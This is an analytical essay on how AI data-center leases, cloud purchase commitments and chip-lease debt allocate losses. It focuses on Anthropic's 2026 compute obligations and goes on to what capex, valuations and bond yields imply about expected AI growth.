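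## Data centers: leases, purchase obligations and who bears the loss

A utility can count on minimum payments from a data center only while its customer can afford them. That customer is often a landlord or a cloud company whose income comes from an AI lab. The lab, the cloud company and the landlord have signed contracts that differ in length and exit terms. If AI demand is lower than expected, the loss falls on whoever still owes money after the others have left their contracts.

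### When each contract starts to cost money

In a building lease, a developer builds a data center and a tenant agrees to rent it, usually for 10 to 20 years. The tenant is bound once it signs, but pays no rent until the developer hands over the building. At Lake Mariner, a site that the developer TeraWulf is building, the tenant is the cloud company Fluidstack, and the site will hold computers for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Fluidstack starts paying as TeraWulf delivers each building, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time.

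A chip lease covers only the processors. The lab rents them for about five years from a company that owns them, and they arrive in stages.

In a cloud purchase, the lab buys computing from a company that supplies both the building and the chips. Large buyers usually sign take-or-pay contracts, which commit them to spending a minimum amount over several years. A lab that spends less than the minimum pays the difference, which is called a true-up. Other cloud contracts instead let either side leave after a fixed notice period.

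Anthropic has signed all of these contracts. The table uses the contract terms in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the description of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX in its prospectus.

| Contract | Size and term | What ends it early |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud purchase from Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Nothing at Anthropic's choice, as it pays any shortfall |
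| Cloud purchase from Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Cloud purchase from Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or late delivery for the capacity that is late |
| Cloud purchase from SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, after a fixed period |
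| Lease of Google's chips | Five years | Nothing short of default |

The first three minimums total $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads each one evenly over its term. But a cloud company earns this money only as it delivers the capacity.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

Reporters who added up the contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus got very different totals. Forlini counted $542–567 billion, including an estimated $125–150 billion for Google chips between 2028 and 2031 that Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. Kahn, who also counted chip leases, got as much as $750 billion. On November 2 Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

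The November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6 billion must include the $70.7 billion, because the 12 months end in September 2027.

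| Period | Falls due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The payments due from 2028 to 2030 are probably uneven, so the total for the highest year could be well over $117 billion. Payments fall after 2030 partly because the chip leases and cloud purchases end. Most of the obligations from the late 2030s onward are therefore probably for buildings, and Anthropic would need new chips to put in them.

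Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, which the $895.4 billion total leaves out. Including them, its expected payments exceed $1 trillion.

### How the revenue turned out

Anthropic brought in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Even with no growth in the fourth quarter, the year's total would be about $50 billion, the top of the range Amodei gave in December 2025.

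Anthropic had to buy compute at short notice because it had ordered too little to meet demand. It spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. This spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations were the main reasons a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss in the third.

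The accounts give a rough estimate of the premium on short-term compute. Anthropic earned about $2.07 per dollar of compute in the second quarter, and at that rate the third quarter's revenue would have needed $8.2 billion of compute. It spent $1.7 billion more. If the higher price explains the whole difference, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute that would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, a premium of about 50%. The estimate is crude because Anthropic also used short-term compute in the second quarter and may have spent more on research in the third.

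With that premium, ordering a dollar too little compute costs 50 cents, while ordering a dollar too much costs up to a dollar. The newsvendor rule puts the best long-term order at about the 33rd percentile of the demand forecast. This makes Amodei's caution look more reasonable than it did under the assumption that a missed dollar of compute meant a lost customer, but only as long as someone has spare compute to rent.

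### Can Anthropic pay?

The $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Kahn reports that Anthropic's contracts for future sales came to about $10.8 billion at the end of June, or 15% of the $70.7 billion. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

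Anthropic's revenue is still growing, but its quarterly growth rate fell from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced that quarter's revenue by about $600 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares company filings, projects revenue for the next four quarters under two assumptions. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion. If growth slows each quarter as sharply as it just did, the total will be $81.7 billion, and quarterly revenue will level off at about $21 billion.

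The slower path would leave Anthropic with a growing shortfall if its costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year, excluding the donation charge. In the first year, revenue of $81.7 billion would fall $12 billion short of costs. From October 2027, with revenue of about $84 billion a year and a compute bill of $117 billion, the shortfall would be about $56 billion a year.

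At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least $56 billion before fees. With the proceeds, the company could cover the shortfall until about the end of 2030. Without them, it would run out of money in early 2030. If revenue instead fell to half its third-quarter level and stayed there, the company's money would last only until early 2029, even with the proceeds.

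To meet its commitments, Anthropic needs its revenue to hold up over the next year or two, but not to keep growing at anything like the recent rate. It also needs revenue to grow again by the end of the decade.

### Payments that may never fall due

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, a building or a permit, or came from contracts that one side could still end. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027. If the rest all fell due before 2031, Anthropic's firm payments would average about $53 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, less than half of the $117 billion average that includes the uncertain payments.

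Cape Fear Advisors lists several of the conditions in the contracts. Anthropic's contract with the cloud company Lambda includes a $34.9 billion portion that ends if Lambda cannot lease a suitable building. Nscale, another cloud company, has promised only to use its best efforts to raise the money for its part. AMD's chip contract depends on the parties agreeing on price, financing and other terms.

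These conditions give Anthropic some protection in a downturn. If demand fell, lenders would probably refuse to finance new AI data centers, the suppliers would miss their conditions, and Anthropic would owe less when it could least afford to pay. But suppliers could also miss the conditions while demand is strong, for example because of a transformer shortage. Anthropic would then lose capacity it needs and have to pay short-term prices again.

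Late delivery has a similar effect. Rent starts at delivery, so a year's delay postpones it by a year. The delay loses sales for a lab that is short of compute, but it gives a lab that ordered too much another year for demand to catch up.

### $45 billion on 90 days' notice

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX shows that a deal's headline value can far exceed what the parties are bound to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) took its headline from SpaceX's prospectus. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX wrote that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. A week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, as reported in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He had asked for the short term in case SpaceX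 needed the computers back.

Both descriptions were accurate. The final prospectus in June said that neither side could give notice during the first three months, so the agreement could end after about six months. Anthropic had therefore committed to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

The two companies have since made the deal much larger. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the June terms with those in Anthropic's October prospectus:

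| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Headline value | $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

From October 2026 to the end of May 2027, Anthropic owes SpaceX less than $25 billion, about a fifth of the new headline figure of $120.5 billion. Kahn's total of $389.9 billion for four suppliers counts the full $120.5 billion. It is not clear how Anthropic counted the agreements in its own total. If neither side terminates, payments for June to September 2027 would come to about $12 billion, more than the $4.3 billion of conditional and terminable payments due in that period. Anthropic must therefore have left the payments for those months out of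 its total or counted them as firm.

SpaceX carries most of the long-term risk. In June the agreement covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so Anthropic was paying about $3,850 per chip each month. At the price used earlier of $80,500 for a chip and its share of a server, SpaceX would need 21 months of rent to recover the cost of the hardware alone, and it can count on only a few months. Many of its chips are older and cost less, so they would take less time to pay off. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily find other customers because compute is scarce. That is reasonable today, but if Anthropic left because demand for AI had collapsed, there would be few other customers.

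The 90-day notice period is also risky for Anthropic. SpaceX could give notice in January and take back the first block of computers in April, before most of Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic would need at least a year to build its own data center.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying for its chips

Anthropic also wanted more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which are made with Broadcom. It did not have the money to buy them when the deal was arranged in early 2026, before most of this year's growth. According to Epoch AI, investors led by funds that Apollo manages agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created solely to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loan, and if the rent stops, the investors have a claim on the chips.

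The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

The debt has three classes, which differ in who gets paid first:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Broadcom covers losses |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom covers losses |
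| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None, and paid after A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Proceeds from a sale go first to classes A1 and A2, and Broadcom covers any shortfall for these two classes, up to $29 billion. The next table shows the losses if Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips were sold.

| Chips sell for | Class B loses | Broadcom pays | Classes A1 and A2 lose |
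|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the debt | $1.7 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 80% | $4.5 billion | $2.4 billion | Nothing |
| 50% | $4.5 billion | $12.8 billion | Nothing |
| 20% | $4.5 billion | $23.1 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

Class B investors lose everything if the chips fetch less than 87% of the debt, and Broadcom bears nearly all of the loss beyond that. If Anthropic defaulted, it would probably be at a time when few companies wanted AI chips, so the lower rows are more realistic. The A1 and A2 investors are therefore relying on a forecast about Broadcom rather than one about AI.

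### What the interest rates say about default

Class B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, and the difference gives a rough idea of how likely the investors think a default is. Let d be the chance that Anthropic defaults in a given year, and suppose that class B investors would then recover 40% of their money. Their expected loss each year is 60% of d. If the extra interest exactly pays for that loss,

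0.60 × d = 2.75%,

so d is about 4.6% a year, or a 21% chance of default at some point in five years.

The investors' real estimate is probably lower. They also want to be paid for taking a risk, and for the fact that losses would come when their other AI investments were falling too. Part of the gap also comes from class B being paid last, rather than from the chance of default. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to A2 investors, which is $660 million a year on $24 billion.

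The 4.6% annual default risk is an upper bound only if class B recovers 40% or less of its money. With no recovery, the same gap implies a default risk of at most 2.75% a year. If Broadcom took over the lease and kept paying the full rent, class B might recover most of its money, and at 70% recovery the gap would allow a default risk of up to 9.2% a year.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the next limit on compute, because investors had lent money relying on a company with less than $9 billion of yearly revenue when it announced the plan. There is less evidence that investors will lend to the lab itself, since they took only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion without a guarantee, and they asked for 8.5% on that part.

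Chip lending has continued since then. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack 71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* put Anthropic's total at $71 billion by August. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of chips by 2028. If each gigawatt needed a $29 billion guarantee, Broadcom would have to guarantee $580 billion for the first 20 GW, and each guarantee would be worth less as the total grew. The structure can grow that far only if investors accept more of the risk or other companies share the guarantees.

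Financing also showed signs of strain by the fall. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers. He has an interest in the matter because SpaceX competes with smaller cloud companies for customers. But in November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that its suppliers might lose their financing and deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

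### Google's promise on the buildings

Google provides similar support for the buildings that house these chips. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers, which Fluidstack rents and makes available to Anthropic. The loans range from $1.3 billion for Abernathy to $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes toward the loan. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf.

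Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt, even though Google, which backs the rent, is a stronger company than Broadcom. The most likely reason is that Google's backing starts only when the lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, which may never open. Chip lenders don't face this risk because the chips are already finished when they pay for them.

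Google would lose money if Anthropic failed, because Anthropic is its cloud customer for at least $121.3 billion, and Google has also invested in the company and guarantees rent on buildings that Anthropic uses. Amazon is also both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which is more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud.

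Both companies could survive the loss. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of each supplier's contract as a share of the supplier's revenue. It was 4.1% for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, but 39% for Broadcom, 63% for SpaceX and about 23 times revenue for Nscale. A company that has to become many times larger to fulfill one contract needs lenders who have confidence in its customer, and those lenders would take much of the loss if the customer left.

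### Five, ten and 20 years

Suppose a site like Lake Mariner opens in 2027 with a 20-year power contract like the one Microsoft signed for the Three Mile Island reactor.

| Contract | Ends | Who has to find a new customer or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip lease, 5 years | 2032 | The cloud company, which still owes rent on the building |
| Building lease, 10 years | 2037, unless the tenant extends it | The developer and its lenders |
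| Power contract, 20 years | 2047 | Whoever signed for the power |

In 2032 the chips return to their owner or go to a buyer of used equipment, and the cloud company needs to find a lab that wants the building for another generation of chips. If it can't, either it or Google pays rent on the empty space for five more years. After 2037 the developer has a ten-year-old building that may not suit new chips.

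The cost of the gap depends on how the owner sets the rent. To recover the cost of a $15 billion building, the earlier figure for one gigawatt, over 20 years with a 7.75% return, the owner would need about $1.50 billion of rent a year. If the tenant left after ten years, the owner would still have about $10.2 billion to recover, two thirds of the building's cost. Recovering everything within ten years would require rent of $2.21 billion a year, 47% more. A careful lender would lend only as much as the rent in the first lease can repay, and the developer's shareholders would bear the risk on the rest.

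Some landlords have avoided the gap by signing longer leases, which shift the risk to the tenant. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts that TeraWulf will deliver in Kentucky in 2027 and 2028.

Anthropic's newest arrangement, a program called Anthropic Direct, is a compromise. Partners find the sites and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the chips for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. Anthropic secures the buildings early but puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain." Chips make up more than half the cost, so Anthropic can delay most of the spending until it has better information. Buildings take the longest and lose value slowly, so ordering them too early loses less money than ordering chips too early.

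### The hyperscalers as tenants

Hyperscalers rent many of the buildings where they run computing for AI labs, and future leases make up $1.3 trillion of the $3 trillion big technology companies have committed.

These leases only appear in full on a company's balance sheet once the landlord hands over the building. Sean reports that at the end of September, Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not started, against about $578 billion of contracted future sales at its cloud business. Anthropic accounts for about 19% of those sales. Its contract ends in 2036, while a 20-year building lease starting in 2028 would end in 2048. Amazon would have to find other customers for the last 12 years. This is easier for Amazon than for a landlord with one building, because Amazon has millions of customers and can move work between sites.

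### Delays and cancellations

Companies have already backed out of some commitments. In March 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Microsoft had backed out of about 2 GW of planned data centers in the United States and Europe over six months, and said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the space. In April 2025 Microsoft also paused a $1 billion project in Licking County, Ohio, near Columbus. Microsoft had not yet firmly leased most of this capacity, so it lost little by leaving. This is weak evidence of falling demand, since its rivals wanted the sites and Microsoft has kept spending heavily.

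Local opponents had blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed $46 billion by March 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Opponents usually block a project before the developer has ordered chips, so most of the money lost was spent on land, permits and lawyers.

In 2026 delays have been the more common problem. According to the June report, builders had started only half of the American data centers due this year. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some computing it rents from other firms was arriving later than planned. Sean reports that Microsoft's capital spending fell short of $50 billion as a result. Anthropic's contract lets it cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, so Microsoft can lose a sale to Anthropic because of a delay at one small cloud company.

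Delays become expensive once the chips have arrived. Chips that cost $22 billion per gigawatt and last five years lose about $370 million of value per gigawatt for each month they sit in storage. If the site is only waiting for a transformer, the owner might pay many times the normal price to get one sooner. A lease that begins on delivery protects the tenant from this loss, and the developer rarely owns the chips, so the loss falls on whoever bought them before the building was ready.

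## What the commitments reveal about expected AI growth

Contracts determine who loses money if AI revenue falls short, but they don't change how much revenue the equipment has to earn. That amount is the lowest revenue forecast that would justify the spending, assuming the buyers are spending only to earn a return on AI.

### The revenue that one year of spending needs

An investment breaks even when

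yearly revenue = capex / useful life + running costs + cost of capital.

The first term spreads the asset's price over the years it is used. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders want on the money invested in it.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Suppose 60% goes to chips and servers that last five years, 40% goes to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and investors want a 10% annual return. The table shows the result in billions of dollars, before running costs.

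| | Chips and servers | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 444 | 296 | 740 |
| Capex divided by useful life | 89 | 15 | 104 |
| Cost of capital at 10% | 44 | 30 | 74 |
| Revenue needed in the first year | 133 | 44 | 178 |

The cost of capital falls as the owners get their money back. Equal annual payments over the first five years would have to be about $152 billion each.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

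| Change | Revenue needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | $178 billion |
| Chips last 3 years | $237 billion |
| Chips last 4 years | $200 billion |
| Chips last 6 years | $163 billion |
| Buildings and power last 10 years | $192 billion |
| Cost of capital is 5% | $141 billion |
| Cost of capital is 15% | $215 billion |

Cutting the chips' life from five years to three adds $59 billion a year, four times as much as halving the life of everything else. The cost of capital also matters, and it may rise. Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) write in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* that investors' capacity for risk may have reached its limit.

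Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of deploying a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and the cost of running it at about $0.2 million a year. At that ratio, $740 billion of equipment would cost $33 billion a year to run, which raises the annual total to about $211 billion. St. Amant and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of capex at the largest cloud companies is for AI. If so, AI would have to bring in about $158 billion a year.

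A single rack easily meets this threshold at today's prices. With the same lives and cost of capital, it needs to earn about $1.3 million a year, while cloud companies list equivalent racks at $6.6–10.1 million a year. Large customers pay less. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX per chip, 72 chips would bring in about $3.3 million a year, so rents could fall by 60% before a fully used rack lost money. Someone who orders a rack today can therefore make money even if prices fall substantially, but only if there are enough customers to fill it alongside all the other racks on order.

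Most of those customers are AI labs, which need customers of their own. Anthropic took in about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, when it came close to breaking even. If labs like Anthropic rented all of the AI capacity, they would need about $270 billion a year from their customers, four times Anthropic's current revenue. The true figure is lower because Meta and Google use much of their compute to improve advertising and search, though no accounts show how much revenue that adds.

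These figures cover one year's spending. If the four companies spent $740 billion every year for five years, they would need about $780 billion a year in revenue by the fifth year, before running costs.

### Goldman Sachs's supply-side model

Lee and Greenbaum expect industry-wide AI capex to grow from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion. They start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center sales and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of spending on compute. They then add the buildings and power plants that the chips would need.

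Under the break-even assumptions above, the owners of this equipment would need about $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2031, before running costs. About $970 billion of that would recover the cost of the equipment, and the rest would cover the cost of capital. For comparison, Carpinelli and colleagues put the revenue of the three largest public clouds, from all their services, at about $350 billion over the four quarters to late 2025.

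Lee and Greenbaum do not forecast AI adoption. Their $7.6 trillion total relies on analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales, which are based partly on its customers' spending plans. The total therefore mostly reflects those plans and can't confirm that they are justified. Lee and Greenbaum find that the useful life of chips affects the total more than any other assumption, for the same reason as in the table above.

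### What share prices require

Investors in AI labs also make forecasts when they buy shares. In an October study, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify the prices investors had paid, which implied valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May.

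Peterson assumed revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years and by 2% a year after that. The cash margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and investment, starts at −10% and rises steadily to its long-run level. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. The table gives revenue in year ten.

| Discount rate | Long-run cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
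| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |

Revenue would have to grow for a decade by 49% a year at OpenAI and 41% at Anthropic in the first row, and by 31% and 23% in the last. About three quarters of each company's value in the first row comes from cash it would earn after year ten, so the result depends heavily on whether the companies can keep their customers into the 2040s.

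Peterson also compared the revenue with an assumed market size. If the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI systems complete, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of it in the first row and 15% in the last.

More recent valuations raise the required revenue. A funding round still under negotiation in October would value OpenAI at $1.43 trillion, and some investors expected Anthropic to reach $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public. At those valuations, the combined revenue would have to be $5.4 trillion in the first case and $1.4 trillion in the last.

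Revenue does not grow as fast as usage. Peterson cites data from the software platform Vercel, where the number of tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's models processed nearly doubled between June and July 2026. The value of that usage at published prices rose by only about 15%.

A share price, like an order for compute, is consistent with many forecasts. An investor who wants a 10% annual return and expects high margins can pay the same price as one who wants 15% and expects nearly four times the revenue. Peterson adds that headline valuations may overstate what the companies are worth, because new investors often receive protections that other shareholders don't have.

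### Racing, supplier finance and overconfidence

Executives often say they are spending to avoid falling behind. Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman both said in 2025 that building too little was a greater risk than building too much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that "there will be overbuild" and that "everybody's going to race," in remarks quoted in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*.

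A race can push spending above what the AI market will pay back. Suppose two companies can each build AI capacity for $100 billion. The AI market will earn $150 billion before construction costs, which the companies split if both build. If only one builds, the other loses $40 billion from its existing business. The table gives one company's result in billions of dollars.

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
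|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −25 | +50 |
| Company doesn't build | −40 | 0 |

Each does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build. Together they spend $200 billion to earn $150 billion from AI, and both know this in advance. An outsider who used the break-even condition would wrongly conclude that they expected to earn at least $200 billion from AI.

This explanation fits companies with a large business to defend, such as Alphabet with its search engine, but it fits new cloud companies much less well because they have no older business to lose. Racing should also eventually produce empty data centers and falling rents. Compute has been scarce so far, which suggests that past orders were not too large, but the orders for 2028 could still be.

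Peterson notes that some investors in AI labs also sell them compute, and $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May came from earlier commitments by hyperscalers. Suppose a chip designer with a gross margin of 75%, roughly what Lee and Greenbaum report for Nvidia's AI chips, invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on the designer's chips. The designer gets $7.5 billion back as gross profit, so it comes out ahead if the shares are worth more than $2.5 billion. The investment is therefore evidence only that the designer values the shares at more than a quarter of what it paid.

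That discount disappears when chips are scarce, because the designer could have sold the same chips to someone else. Supplier finance should therefore distort prices most when demand is weak. It also affects the labs' valuations more than the hyperscalers' capex, because the hyperscalers fund most of their capex with their own profits and borrowing.

Companies can also be wrong. Even if forecasts are right on average, the most optimistic companies buy the most. Suppose five companies estimate that a data center will earn $60, $80, $100, $120 and $140 billion, when the true figure is $100 billion. If there is enough equipment for two of them, the buyers will be the companies that expect $120 billion and $140 billion, and they will overestimate the earnings by 30% on average.

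*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) proposes estimating an asset's value from its expected cash flows and watching whether the market price keeps rising above it. They would also want to see explosive price growth, extreme investor sentiment and weak revenue before calling it a bubble. In May they concluded that the technology was real but that parts of the market, including privately held AI labs and speculative data center projects, showed signs of a bubble, while the largest public companies had more support from revenue. The test's weakness is that its estimate of value is itself a forecast of AI demand, so analysts with different forecasts can disagree about whether the same price is a bubble.

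Later success would not prove that the forecasts were reasonable either. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which excessive optimism finances capital that remains after share prices fall. If the optimism lasts long enough for the capital stock to pass a threshold, the economy settles permanently at a higher level of capital, with higher wages. If prices correct sooner, the economy returns to where it started.

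### Chips are the most specific bet on AI

Builders who expect little from AI might still order assets that have other uses. Economists call an asset specific if it would lose much of its value in another use. Buying a more specific asset therefore reveals more about the buyer's forecast for AI.

AI chips are highly specialized. Owners can move older chips to less demanding AI tasks, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, but ordinary cloud services such as web hosting run mainly on a different type of processor. A buyer therefore needs strong AI demand for most of the chips' roughly five-year life.

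The extra cost of an AI data center gives a rough measure of how much of the investment depends on AI. Lee and Greenbaum put a traditional cloud data center at about $10 million per megawatt and a next-generation AI one at $15–20 million. At $15 million per megawatt, an owner who had to rent to ordinary cloud customers would have overpaid by $5 million, or about a third of the cost. The owner could recover the other two thirds only if ordinary cloud services grew fast enough to fill the space. A power plant is less specialized because it can sell its electricity to anyone the grid reaches.

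| Asset, for one gigawatt | Cost | Part that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $22 billion | Nearly all |
| Building | $15 billion | About $5 billion |
| Power plant | $2.5 billion | Little, if the plant can reach other customers |

About two thirds of the cost is therefore a bet on AI, and most of that bet is settled within five years of the chips' arrival. Alphabet's electricity contracts of up to 26 years are not evidence that it expects an AI boom to last until the 2050s.

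### Transformative AI or a very large software market

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers economic growth from capex. The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $155 billion in 2022, and the paper projects $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since no company had published one for that year.

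In Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of capital for a company rises in proportion to its sector's productivity, so companies that want much more capital at the same cost must expect it to produce much more. Assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even, they find that AI-sector productivity has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment they project through 2027. That increase alone adds about five percentage points to American GDP by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI could take over, expected a much smaller effect, with AI raising productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

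Their most optimistic scenario adds 58 percentage points by 2030, with AI making up 39% of the economy. This assumes a 50% chance, in each of two years, of another productivity jump of the same size. They chose that probability to match the wide range of industry forecasts. The spending therefore supports the five points, while the larger numbers depend on those forecasts.

Even the five points depend on the assumption that companies invest only to earn a return and judge that return correctly. If part of the spending comes from racing or overconfidence, the implied growth is lower.

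To pay off, the orders placed so far need a software market with revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Lee and Greenbaum's path to 2031 would need well over a trillion. Revenue on that scale probably requires AI to do work that companies now pay people for, but it doesn't require the whole economy to grow several times faster. The size of the orders doesn't rule out transformative AI, because someone who expects such growth may still order no more than this, as Dario Amodei's caution shows.

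### What bond prices add

Interest rates offer a separate test, because lenders who expect AI to transform the economy should want different terms even if they never invest in AI. The argument starts from a standard rule for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γg + p.

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings useless, such as human extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and p is zero, the rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth instead, they have less reason to save, and the rate rises to 11%. With growth still at 2%, a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate from 3% to 8%.

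Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in 2023 that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not a single thing, so faster growth need not raise rates in the way the 2023 argument requires.

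Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how American government bonds moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns on these bonds, fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, they drew thousands of random sets of dates from the same years. After they adjusted for having tested many bonds, the probability of the result arising by chance was 4% over a window of 15 trading days before and after each release, and 13% over 30 trading days.

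They then used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner from 13 after which they expected it later. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. So good news about AI progress lowered interest rates, although under the standard rule it should raise them.

Taken at face value, the rule implies that each release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The extreme outcomes include both extinction and an economy so rich that savings no longer matter. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) showed in an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, that the two have the same effect on bond prices. Over all 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi call such estimates surprisingly large and consider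 other models.

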